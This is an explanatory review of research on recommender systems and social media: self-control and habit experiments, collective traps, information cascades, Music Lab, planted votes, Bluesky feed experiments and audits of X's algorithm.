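The next table starts with feed X ($\bar v = 3$, $q = 0.75$, $W = 1$) and changes only its moreishness.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
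| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8/9 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

As the feed becomes more moreish, engagement rises steadily until the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is always highest at the setting that leaves her with no gain. The platform cannot tell from the length of her sessions whether her gain is falling. If they grow from four items to five, the feed may have become more moreish, which lowers her gain to 7, or her interest may last longer ($q = 0.8$), which raises it to 10.

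Tempting items are often better too. If the value of each item in the table were $3 + p$ instead of 3, her gain would rise to 9 at a moreishness of 0.5 and then fall, reaching zero near 0.92, when sessions last almost 16 items. Engagement would therefore be a good guide to her gain up to a moreishness of 0.5, but a bad one above that.

In this model, though, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows how a session is likely to go, so she would never open feed Y, which leaves her worse off by 10. Such a feed can keep its users only if they misjudge how long they will stay, open the app on impulse, or have something to lose by staying away. Experiments offer some evidence on all three.

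### Paying people to put the phone down

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these combined.

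The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

Allcott and colleagues interpret this persistence as habit formation, meaning that using an app now increases demand for it later. They don't know what causes it. People may have lost the reflex of reaching for the phone, or their online friendships may have lapsed. A recommender system also collects less data on someone who is away, so a less engaging feed could have had the same effect. The lasting drop therefore doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

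Habits can also be welcome, as exercise can be. To test whether people were using the apps against their own plans, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool that closed each app after a daily time limit. Participants chose the limits, which took effect the next day. Some could extend a limit immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not extend it at all. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 89% set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last weeks of the study. The tool lowered use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which someone who always followed her plans would have no reason to do.

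People predicted their use fairly well, and the control group underestimated it by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, after the researchers reminded them of their recent average. Misjudged time therefore explains only a little of why anyone would open a feed like Y. Impulse may explain more, because over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up. That is hard to reconcile with a model in which the reflective self decides when a session starts.

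Knowing about a habit also did little to make people act on it. Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that the effects would last. Anyone who took this into account should have started cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. The early reduction was only about an eighth of what the researchers' model would predict for such a person.

### From 24 minutes to 48

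Allcott and colleagues estimate that weak self-control accounts for 31% of the time their participants spent on these apps, a share well above the 16% reduction from the limits. The difference comes from habit. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the researchers treat this as the direct effect of temptation. From the way the effect of the payments faded, they estimate that an extra minute a day in one three-week period leads to 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. Continued indefinitely, these after-effects add up to about 0.49. The extra minutes have after-effects of their own, so in the long run the total is

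$$24.3 \times (1 + 0.49 + 0.49^2 + \dots) = \frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day}$$

and 48 minutes is 31% of 153.

Only the first half of this was measured directly. If the model were right about habit, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded. On the other hand, they assume that the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely because many participants could extend them. Their estimates were above 31% under most of the alternative assumptions they tried, and also when they weighted the sample to look more like the American population.

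People still spent part of the time they saved on screens. They spent about 12 of the 22 minutes on other phone apps, for which they were less likely to have set limits, and reported using the restricted apps for roughly 4 more minutes a day on other devices. The payments caused no detectable shift to other apps.

*Digital addiction*, a policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), estimates that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Because the effect varies so much, they favour tools that let people choose how much help they want, such as limits that an app offers prominently or switches on by default. A short wait before a user can extend a limit might be enough, if the temptation passes quickly.

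None of this evidence isolates the effect of recommender systems. The experiment restricted whole apps, and web browsers alone accounted for 44 of the 153 minutes. It also included nobody under 18 and predates most of the growth in short video, which could have made the problem worse. Switching Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election reduced the time they spent there, but that experiment doesn't show whether they had wanted to spend that time.

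In the 2026 paper, a feature is addictive if it makes people want to restrict their future use, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more. Both kinds increase watch time. To tell them apart, researchers could randomly turn autoplay or algorithmic ranking on and off for people who have a limit-setting tool, and see whether they choose tighter or looser limits.

### A campus that would pay to log off

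Time limits help someone who wants to use an app less whatever other people do, but not someone who uses it because everybody else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for the second problem by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they valued four weeks of TikTok or Instagram under three conditions. The figures below are averages for people who used the platform, and also appear in *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

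| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave while others stayed | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need to leave when the other participants were also being asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to be off | $24 | $6 |

Economists would usually take the first row as evidence that students valued the platforms. The last row shows that the average user would have paid to leave them if the other users left too.

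One person can hold both views, as the TikTok averages show when treated as a single student's answers. If a campus without TikTok is worth 0 to her, using TikTok along with everybody else is worth −24, and staying off it while the others use it is worth −24 − 55 = −79. She opens the app because −24 is better than −79, and a student with perfect self-control would do the same. A time limit would only push her towards the worse outcome. She needs the others to leave with her, and she cannot arrange that on her own.

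Bursztyn and colleagues emphasize that people can fall into such a trap even if they have self-control and accurate expectations. The trap also explains the puzzle of feed Y. A user might be 10 worse off than she would be if the feed didn't exist, and still open it every evening because missing what her friends are discussing would leave her 15 worse off. This cannot happen in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where the value of leaving doesn't depend on how many others use the platform.

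The researchers asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they kept using it. Of these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mainly gave reasons that the researchers classed as fear of missing out. Only 5% of the students would have preferred to live without map apps, which makes it less likely that the results reflect a general dislike of technology companies or the way the researchers framed the questions.

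The researchers could later offer a student a randomly chosen payment to leave the platform on her own, which she would receive only if her answers showed that it was enough. They told participants that the joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of that happening at about 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence.

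The general pattern is more certain than the exact amounts. Answers to the money question implied that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if everyone had left the platform. When the researchers asked whether users would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, reversing the order. The first question concerned four weeks on a single campus and the second the whole world, but this evidence still doesn't clearly show that TikTok is the worse trap. Students also share a social life more than most adults do. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

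Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in such a market can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. TikTok, for example, hides the comments on videos from people without an account. The researchers suggest that a feed or notification system could do something similar by favouring whatever people would most regret missing, but their experiment didn't test this.

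Parents face a similar problem when they give a child a phone because all the other children have one. Allcott and colleagues describe an American pledge, Wait Until 8th, in which parents promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade and school have signed.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. If weak self-control keeps some students online longer, the others miss more when they are offline, so they may stay online longer too. The estimate of 31% does not include this effect.

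### What users say they want from a feed

These experiments did not change the feed itself, but surveys can ask people about it. The Science Media Centre's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* collects expert comments from September 2026 on an Australian plan to require an off switch for algorithmic feeds. In it, Lisa Harrison of Flinders University cites a 2025 survey of 6,217 people in six countries and says that only one in five would switch off personalised recommendations.

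For the original study, *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), researchers asked people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US which option they would prefer for their social media feeds. The respondents answered in October and November 2022, and the paper appeared in a journal issue dated 2025.

| Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on what you watched or read before | 37.8% |
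| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
| Content presented randomly | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

The "one in five" figure comes from the third option, which describes a random feed. Hardly anyone offers such a feed, and few people would enjoy it. The survey had no suitable answer for people who wanted their friends' posts in chronological order, so it may well understate the demand for that kind of feed. The share choosing the random feed varied little between platforms, from 16.1% for the video app Kwai to 20.9% for Facebook. Excluding those who didn't know, it was about one in four overall. People who knew more about how feeds work, or worried more about privacy, were more likely to choose the random feed.

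The campaign group People vs Big Tech reported a very different figure. Its *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens* (2024) describes a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults, in which 61% wanted recommender systems based on "behavioural profiling" turned off. The countries and dates differ from those of the six-country survey, but the wording probably matters more. Recommendations based on what you have watched can also be described as based on behavioural profiling, which sounds much worse.

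The six-country survey recorded intentions, and according to the survey report, people may not act on them. Jean Burgess of Queensland University of Technology, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks most users are unlikely to stick with a non-algorithmic feed that fails to engage them. Some evidence on behaviour comes from X, where the choice is easy to find. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment there were already using the chronological feed when the experiment began. The experiment covered only one platform and its participants were paid volunteers, but it suggests that "one in five" is not an unreasonable guess about behaviour.

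Many people want an option between accepting recommendation algorithms as they are and turning them off. The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)* covers 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. Of these, 68% wanted more control over the content of their feeds, 57% said algorithms made them spend longer online than they intended, and 50% saw practical benefits, such as saving time.

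Unhappy users don't agree on what is wrong, either. The Reuters Institute found that some people disliked personalised news because it was bad at guessing their interests, while others disliked it because it was good at this and they feared missing important stories outside those interests. A more accurate recommender would please the first group and worry the second. A platform that wanted to rank posts by stated preference would have to ask about particular posts, because it could infer little about them from general attitudes like these.

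### Whether plans should outrank impulses

Kleinberg and colleagues treat what users want on reflection as what they really want, and most of the case that people overuse platforms depends on this assumption. But plans can be mere good intentions. People also plan to read more novels and go to bed earlier, and may not be much worse off when they don't.

The time-limit experiment partly supports this objection. If participants had kept strictly to the limits they set, their earlier use would have fallen by an average of 53 minutes a day. It fell by 22, mainly because they extended the limits. Some of those extensions were presumably lapses, but others must have been sensible, such as when somebody stayed on to finish a conversation with her sister. Allcott and colleagues are studying the different waiting times in separate work, which could help distinguish the two. If people who have to wait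 two minutes usually lose interest in extending a limit, they were probably acting on impulse, but if they wait and then carry on, the limit may have been too strict.

Another reason to doubt the demand for limits is that only 5% of the people surveyed at the start already used an app to limit their phone use. Allcott and colleagues suggest that existing tools may be too easy to evade, people may not know about them, or the lost time may not be worth much. The experiment may also have exaggerated the demand, since its surveys led participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. Still, most participants kept their limits for weeks without being paid to, and 58% would give up at least some money for them, though the average of $4.20 comes to only about 20 cents a day.

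Researchers also disagree about how to define social media "addiction". The *DSM-5*, the American handbook for diagnosing mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but has no such entry for social media. Allcott and colleagues use the word in an economist's sense, for a habit combined with a self-control problem. That definition can be measured, but it includes people who are not ill, such as someone who watches ten minutes more than she planned each day, partly from habit. Their questionnaire is broad as well. It counts using a phone to relax before sleep as a sign of moderate addiction, and 84% of participants reported at least one such sign often or always. The difference between the economic and medical meanings matters more now that lawyers and legislators have taken up the word.

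In the same survey, 42% of respondents said they used their phone the right amount, and only 19% thought it made their lives worse. The people paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of well-being, mostly because they concentrated better and were less distracted. The researchers detected no change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, although three weeks may be too short for these to change.

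Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year in total. They compare this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users. If these estimates are right, people can waste a lot of time on an app and still gain far more from it than they lose.

Economists usually value a platform by finding out how much people must be paid to leave it while everyone else stays. Bursztyn and colleagues object that this amount includes compensation for being left out, which people would not need if the platform didn't exist. The average TikTok user in their study would have needed $55 to leave on their own, so the usual method would count them as a satisfied customer, but the same user would have paid $24 to have the whole group leave.

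## Experiments on copying the crowd

Herd behaviour means doing or choosing something because other people visibly do. Some students, for example, stay on TikTok because everybody else is there. People may also copy strangers, without any fear of missing out, simply because the strangers might know something. Like counts and popularity rankings make strangers' choices easy to see.

### How sensible people can all be wrong

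In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that a crowd of rational people can settle on a bad choice. This happens through an information cascade, in which each person rationally copies earlier choices and ignores what she privately knows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory and works through its simplest case.

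Suppose people choose one after another between two new apps, A and B. A is better, but nobody knows this, and at the start everyone thinks each app is equally likely to be better. Each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. She can see what earlier people chose, but not their hints. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she tosses a coin.

Ann goes first and follows her hint. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it differs, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

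| First two choices | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both A (right) | 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 | Everyone chooses A |
| Both B (wrong) | 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9 | Everyone chooses B |
| One of each | 2/9 | The third person starts afresh |

Carol goes third. Suppose Ann and Bob both chose A, but her own hint favours B. Ann and Bob are 2.5 times as likely to both choose A when A is better (5/9) as when B is better (2/9), while Carol's hint is only twice as likely when B is better. The odds still favour A by 5 to 4, so she chooses it. She would choose A whatever her hint, so others can't infer her hint from her choice. The fourth person therefore has the same evidence from the crowd as Carol had and copies too, as does everyone after that.

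Each new pair after a tie faces the same odds, so the crowd ends up wrong with probability

$$\frac{2/9}{5/9 + 2/9} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 29\%$$

One person alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd barely improves on that. If 101 people had compared their hints and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people follow their own hint when the evidence is balanced, which makes Bob's choice more informative and reduces the crowd's error to 20%, but no lower, however many people join.

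A cascade is also fragile, because even after a thousand people have chosen A, the only evidence for it is what the first two choices provided. A single public review, no more reliable than one private hint, would make people use their own hints again. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this could explain why fashions in surgery and quack medicine have come and gone abruptly.

The result depends on how much each choice reveals about the chooser's hint. In Banerjee's model, people choose from a continuous range of options but are rewarded only for the exact right one, and early choosers can still lead everyone to a wrong one. If near misses are rewarded nearly as well and people can adjust their choices finely, each choice reveals the hint behind it and the crowd eventually learns the truth. The crowd also learns the truth if some people receive hints of almost unlimited accuracy. A like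 button is closer to the simple case, because it records that someone pressed it but not how sure they were.

### Information, approval and coordination

People also copy to win approval or to coordinate. Someone may praise a film because her friends would think less of her if she didn't, or choose a messaging app because it is useless unless her friends have it. The students on TikTok were probably copying mostly to coordinate.

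New information affects these kinds of copying differently. It can end a cascade quickly, because people were copying only because they lacked better information. Pressure to conform tends to keep behaviour stable, since people are still penalised for standing out even when everyone knows the crowd is wrong. People who are coordinating may be unable to switch to another app even when they all agree it is better.

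People can copy others' choices without any change in their own tastes. Someone copying for information has changed her belief about the app, and someone copying for approval or coordination gets something from the choice besides the app itself. Researchers can isolate copying for information by having people choose alone, among things that are no more useful when others have them.

### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

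Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, for the "Music Lab" experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Participants saw a list of 48 songs by bands they had never heard of. They could listen to any song, rate it, and then download it. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

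The researchers randomly divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". All the songs started at zero in every world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. This allowed the researchers to watch the same market develop eight times. They measured a song's unpredictability as

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share of downloads in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs that eight worlds make. A song that took 6% of downloads in four worlds and 1% in the other four would score about 2.9 percentage points. With 48 songs, an equal share would be 2.1%.

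Seeing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds. It also made success harder to predict. Songs' shares of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in that group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

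Anyone who saw only one of these worlds would probably conclude that its hits were what people wanted. A platform is in the same position because it has records of only one history. If a song does well partly because it did well early on, the download figures overstate how much more people like it than its rivals.

### What ranking by popularity adds

In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In a second, Salganik and colleagues showed participants in the eight worlds the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. The songs' success became even more unequal and unpredictable.

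Ranking can do this even if nobody pays attention to the counts. Suppose two songs are equally good, the site puts whichever is ahead at the top, and the top song gets seven of every ten downloads because more people try it. The song that gets the first download then has a 57% chance of staying ahead for good. Once it leads by five, the other song has less than a 2% chance of catching up. If people also treat a high count as a sign of quality, the leader's advantage grows.

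The second experiment changed both the layout and the order of the songs, so it cannot separate the effect of a song's position in the list from that of a more noticeable count. Still, a site that sorts by popularity creates both effects at once. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, reviews and far more than 48 songs.

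Although a personalised feed shows different posts to different people, past engagement with a post usually helps determine who sees it next. A platform could correct for this by ranking posts by engagement per view, so that a post gains nothing just from being shown more often. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes a 2026 trial that uses parallel worlds to test such rules on a feed whose items disappear within 48 hours. Its central hypothesis is that rules that spread attention more evenly may also make success less predictable. If so, a platform could not expect to undo both the inequality and the unpredictability seen in Music Lab by changing one rule.

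### One planted vote

In Music Lab, the early counts came from real listeners, so they contained some information about the songs. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a first vote that was assigned at random. For five months, on a news site similar to Reddit where readers vote comments up or down, they randomly gave some comments an initial positive vote and others a negative one. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments.

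A planted up-vote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up. If one reader in twenty would normally have done so, about one in fifteen would with the planted vote. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

Planted down-votes attracted more negative votes, but also more positive ones from readers who seemed to be correcting an unfair score, and the two roughly cancelled out. The simple cascade model does not predict this difference between up-votes and down-votes. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, suggested to MIT News that the site may have had a generally positive culture, in which case the correction might not occur elsewhere.

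A planted vote could raise a comment's score by changing readers' opinions or by attracting a more favourable set of voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says that separating these effects was a major technical challenge. The planted votes led more people to vote, but the researchers found little sign that the votes attracted different types of people. The share of up-votes also changed within groups of similar users. Taylor concludes that changed opinions account for at least part of the effect.

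The experiment measured opinions of comments, and voting takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence about what people want. The effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, technology, "fun" or general news. It also depended on whether readers were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. The experiment doesn't show that readers copied others purely for information, because a reader might vote as her friends did either because she trusts their judgement or because she wants to support them, and the voting data can't distinguish these motives.

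### Crowds of AI agents

The planted vote was artificial, since the researchers assigned it at random and it reflected no reader's judgement. Readers had no way of knowing this. They might respond differently to a group they knew consisted of AI agents, but neither this experiment nor Music Lab tested that possibility. The experiments with invented predictions suggest that people can discount an artificial opinion if they have a reason to.

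How much people should discount a group of agents depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents, each right two times in three, all recommend app A. If their errors are independent, the odds for A are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If they are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the odds are only 2 to 1, however many copies there are. Someone whose own hint favours B, and is as reliable as one agent, should follow the agents if they are independent and toss a coin if they are copies, but the two groups would look identical on a screen.

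A good experiment would give everyone the same three answers but tell some participants that they came from three people, others that they came from three unrelated AI systems, and the rest that they came from three copies of one system. If participants followed the copies as readily as the unrelated systems, they would be treating repetition as evidence. Having some participants answer in private would show whether they also wanted the group's approval. The results would bear on the argument that AI could gain influence through herding, since an operator can produce copies far more cheaply than it can recruit people.

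### Three feeds on Bluesky

A feed also gives people an impression of what others think is normal. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Of these, 1,834 logged in to their feed at least once and 1,475 completed the study.

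The engagement feed started with the posts that had attracted the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then picked out those most similar to posts the user had liked. The control feed showed the newest posts first. Unlike the chronological feeds in the experiments on Facebook and X, it drew on all of Bluesky. The third feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also ranked posts by predicted engagement, but it lowered the scores of toxic political and social posts and raised the scores of constructive ones. It also penalised people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1%.

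The pilot version shows how gentle such an adjustment can be. It left out the penalty for frequent posters and scored each post as

$$\frac{0.965\,t + 1.02\,c}{t + c} \times \ln(\text{likes})$$

where $t$ and $c$ are the estimated probabilities that a reader would call the post toxic or constructive. Take two examples from the paper's supplement, an insult aimed at a journalist ($t = 0.823$, $c = 0.146$) and an argument for reducing inequality ($t = 0.015$, $c = 0.743$). If the insult had 1,000 likes, the argument would need only about 740 to rank above it. Yet in the pilot this was enough to cut toxic posts from 4.3% of the top 250 to 2.8%, close to their 2.9% share of all posts.

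In the main experiment, the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content more than anything else. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports an increase over the control feed of about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a smaller post-election figure of 57.3% for political posts alone, so the rise in outrage was presumably larger.

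Popularity explains part of this. At the peak, 15.8% of the posts that reached users from outside their networks were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from accounts in their networks. The outside posts were in the feeds because they were popular across the platform. As in Music Lab, a ranker that starts from what is already popular passes on the choices of whoever engaged first. On Bluesky, those people seem to have favoured angrier material than the average user posted.

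The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight attributes this to giving frequent posters less weight, without telling the algorithm to moderate content. But the formula also penalised toxic political posts directly, so some of the fall in toxicity was by design. The feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although it was supposed to promote them. The frequent posters it gave less weight wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people.

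### Misjudging what others accept

Each week, participants estimated how much political and toxic content there was on Bluesky, and how acceptable other users found posting toxic political content. They also said how acceptable they found it themselves. The table compares the engagement feed with the control feed on 100-point scales.

| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| How acceptable others find toxic political posts | −5.19 | −4.78 |
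| How acceptable the participant finds them | −4.15 | −4.05 |
| Estimated share of toxic content | −3.75 | No clear difference |
| Estimated share of political content | −3.22 | No clear difference |
| Extremity of the participant's own political views | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Brady and colleagues found that users of the engagement feed thought others were less tolerant of toxic posts than they really were. (A quotation in Northwestern University's press release reverses this finding.) The researchers had expected the opposite, that people who saw more toxic posts would think others approved of them. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign that the community disapproves.

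The loss of accuracy was small. In an analysis that allows for how often people logged in, the control group overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points before the election, and the engagement group underestimated it by about 3, so the feed changed the direction of the average error more than its size. The engagement group was more accurate about the amount of toxic content, overestimating it by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 33 for the control group. The distortion was clearer for hostility between the parties, which users of the engagement feed overestimated, especially after the election.

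The second row of the table is the study's closest evidence of a change in what people want. Users of the engagement feed became less accepting of toxic posts, so the feed seems to have put them off the material it was promoting. Their positions on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues did not detectably change, and nearly all the differences were within one point out of 100.

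Behaviour changed little too. The engagement feed slightly increased people's engagement with posts about social groups and reduced their engagement with negative and toxic posts. It had no significant effect on engagement with moral, positive or political posts. The diversified feed did not significantly change any of these compared with the engagement feed. The number of weekly logins was about the same for all three feeds. This is weak evidence about whether a calmer feed would lose users, because participants had to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

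*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants overestimated how normal such posts were, which statistically helped to explain why they intended to post more of them. A "bridging" algorithm, designed to favour posts that appeal across political divides, reduced this content but made people underestimate how common some of it was.

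On Bluesky, the engagement feed contained more political and toxic content, but before the election the people using it thought there was less of both on the platform than the control group did. People in a simulated network can judge what is common from little besides the feed, whereas Bluesky users already had impressions of the platform. The laboratory studies also measured what people intended to post, and intentions are easier to change than behaviour.

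Who took part may matter more. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with the divisive content, and small groups at the edges of the network produce and promote most of it. If a feed encourages those people by making their posts look popular, an experiment on ordinary users could miss the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to recruit the frequent posters and change both what they see and how much attention their posts receive.

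## Audits of what working platforms amplify

Brady and colleagues knew how their Bluesky feeds ranked posts because they had built them. Outsiders have to infer what X, YouTube or TikTok promotes by looking at what users are shown. Some audits suggest that ranking amplifies hostility, while others suggest that people mostly watch what they would have chosen anyway. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared the feeds with different baselines.

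### Three ways to audit a feed

One method is to recruit real users and have them install a browser extension that records their feeds. The extension can capture the algorithmic feed and the chronological one for the same person at almost the same moment, so neither the person's tastes nor the day's news can explain a difference between the two feeds.

Researchers can also audit a platform with sock puppets, which are artificial accounts whose clicks are scripted. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes one such audit, in which the accounts' feeds leaned Republican. To check whether popularity could explain the lean, the researchers calculated what the feeds would have contained if they had depended only on views, likes, shares and similar measures. Scripted accounts cost little and are easy to control. But Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues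 (2023) point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that even if an account that always follows recommendations ends up with extreme videos, a person with the same history might have found equally extreme ones on her own.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, replaced the script with a language model that simulates how someone of a given age, education and political outlook would react to each post. Accounts with the same instructions follow the same rules of behaviour, so researchers can change one detail, such as the age on the profile, and see whether the feed changes.

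| Design | What it can show about cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with a browser extension | How the algorithm changes what these people are offered at that moment | How it influenced them earlier, including whom they follow |
| Artificial accounts with a script | How the platform responds to a given pattern of clicks | Whether anyone clicks like that, and what people would have chosen anyway |
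| AI agents | How the platform responds to a given persona, or to one changed detail | Whether real people would react as the model does |

### The tweets people got and the tweets they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter that Smitha Milli and colleagues ran in February 2023 using a browser extension. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations.

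| Outcome | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets chosen by the algorithm and 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility to an out-group appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively. The changes in feeling are reactions to single tweets, so they are weak evidence about lasting attitudes.

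Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. Yet users in the audit only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. People may react to hostile posts they would rather not see, or they may have disliked some tweets for coming from the other side. The algorithm slightly widened their political reading by raising the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%, while their own side's share hardly changed (48% and 50%).

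### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated, scored them 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the participant wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

Nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and insults aimed at the reader's own side. A Democrat would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats but about as many on Republicans. Milli and colleagues therefore warn that ranking by stated preference could reinforce what people already believe and so strengthen echo chambers. The new ranking did not significantly change how people felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed.

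That trade-off may be avoidable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell much further and readers did not see more from their own side. The researchers also had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. With 1,500 candidates, a platform might find civil posts by opponents that people would be happy to read.

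*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were less likely to choose the "ideal" items and enjoyed them less, but they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This suggests that a platform could keep more users over time even if it initially gets fewer clicks. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven large platforms who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. However, people click on posts far more often than they answer surveys, so a system has much less survey data to learn from.

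### Nineteen values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared users' feeds with their values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, measured how much each cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and recorded their feeds with a browser extension. A language model estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers then examined which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

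They compared two orderings of the 19 values, one by their importance to the user and one by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts that expressed them. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{19\,(19^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places between value $i$'s positions in the two lists. Identical lists score 1, reversed lists score −1 and unrelated lists score about 0.

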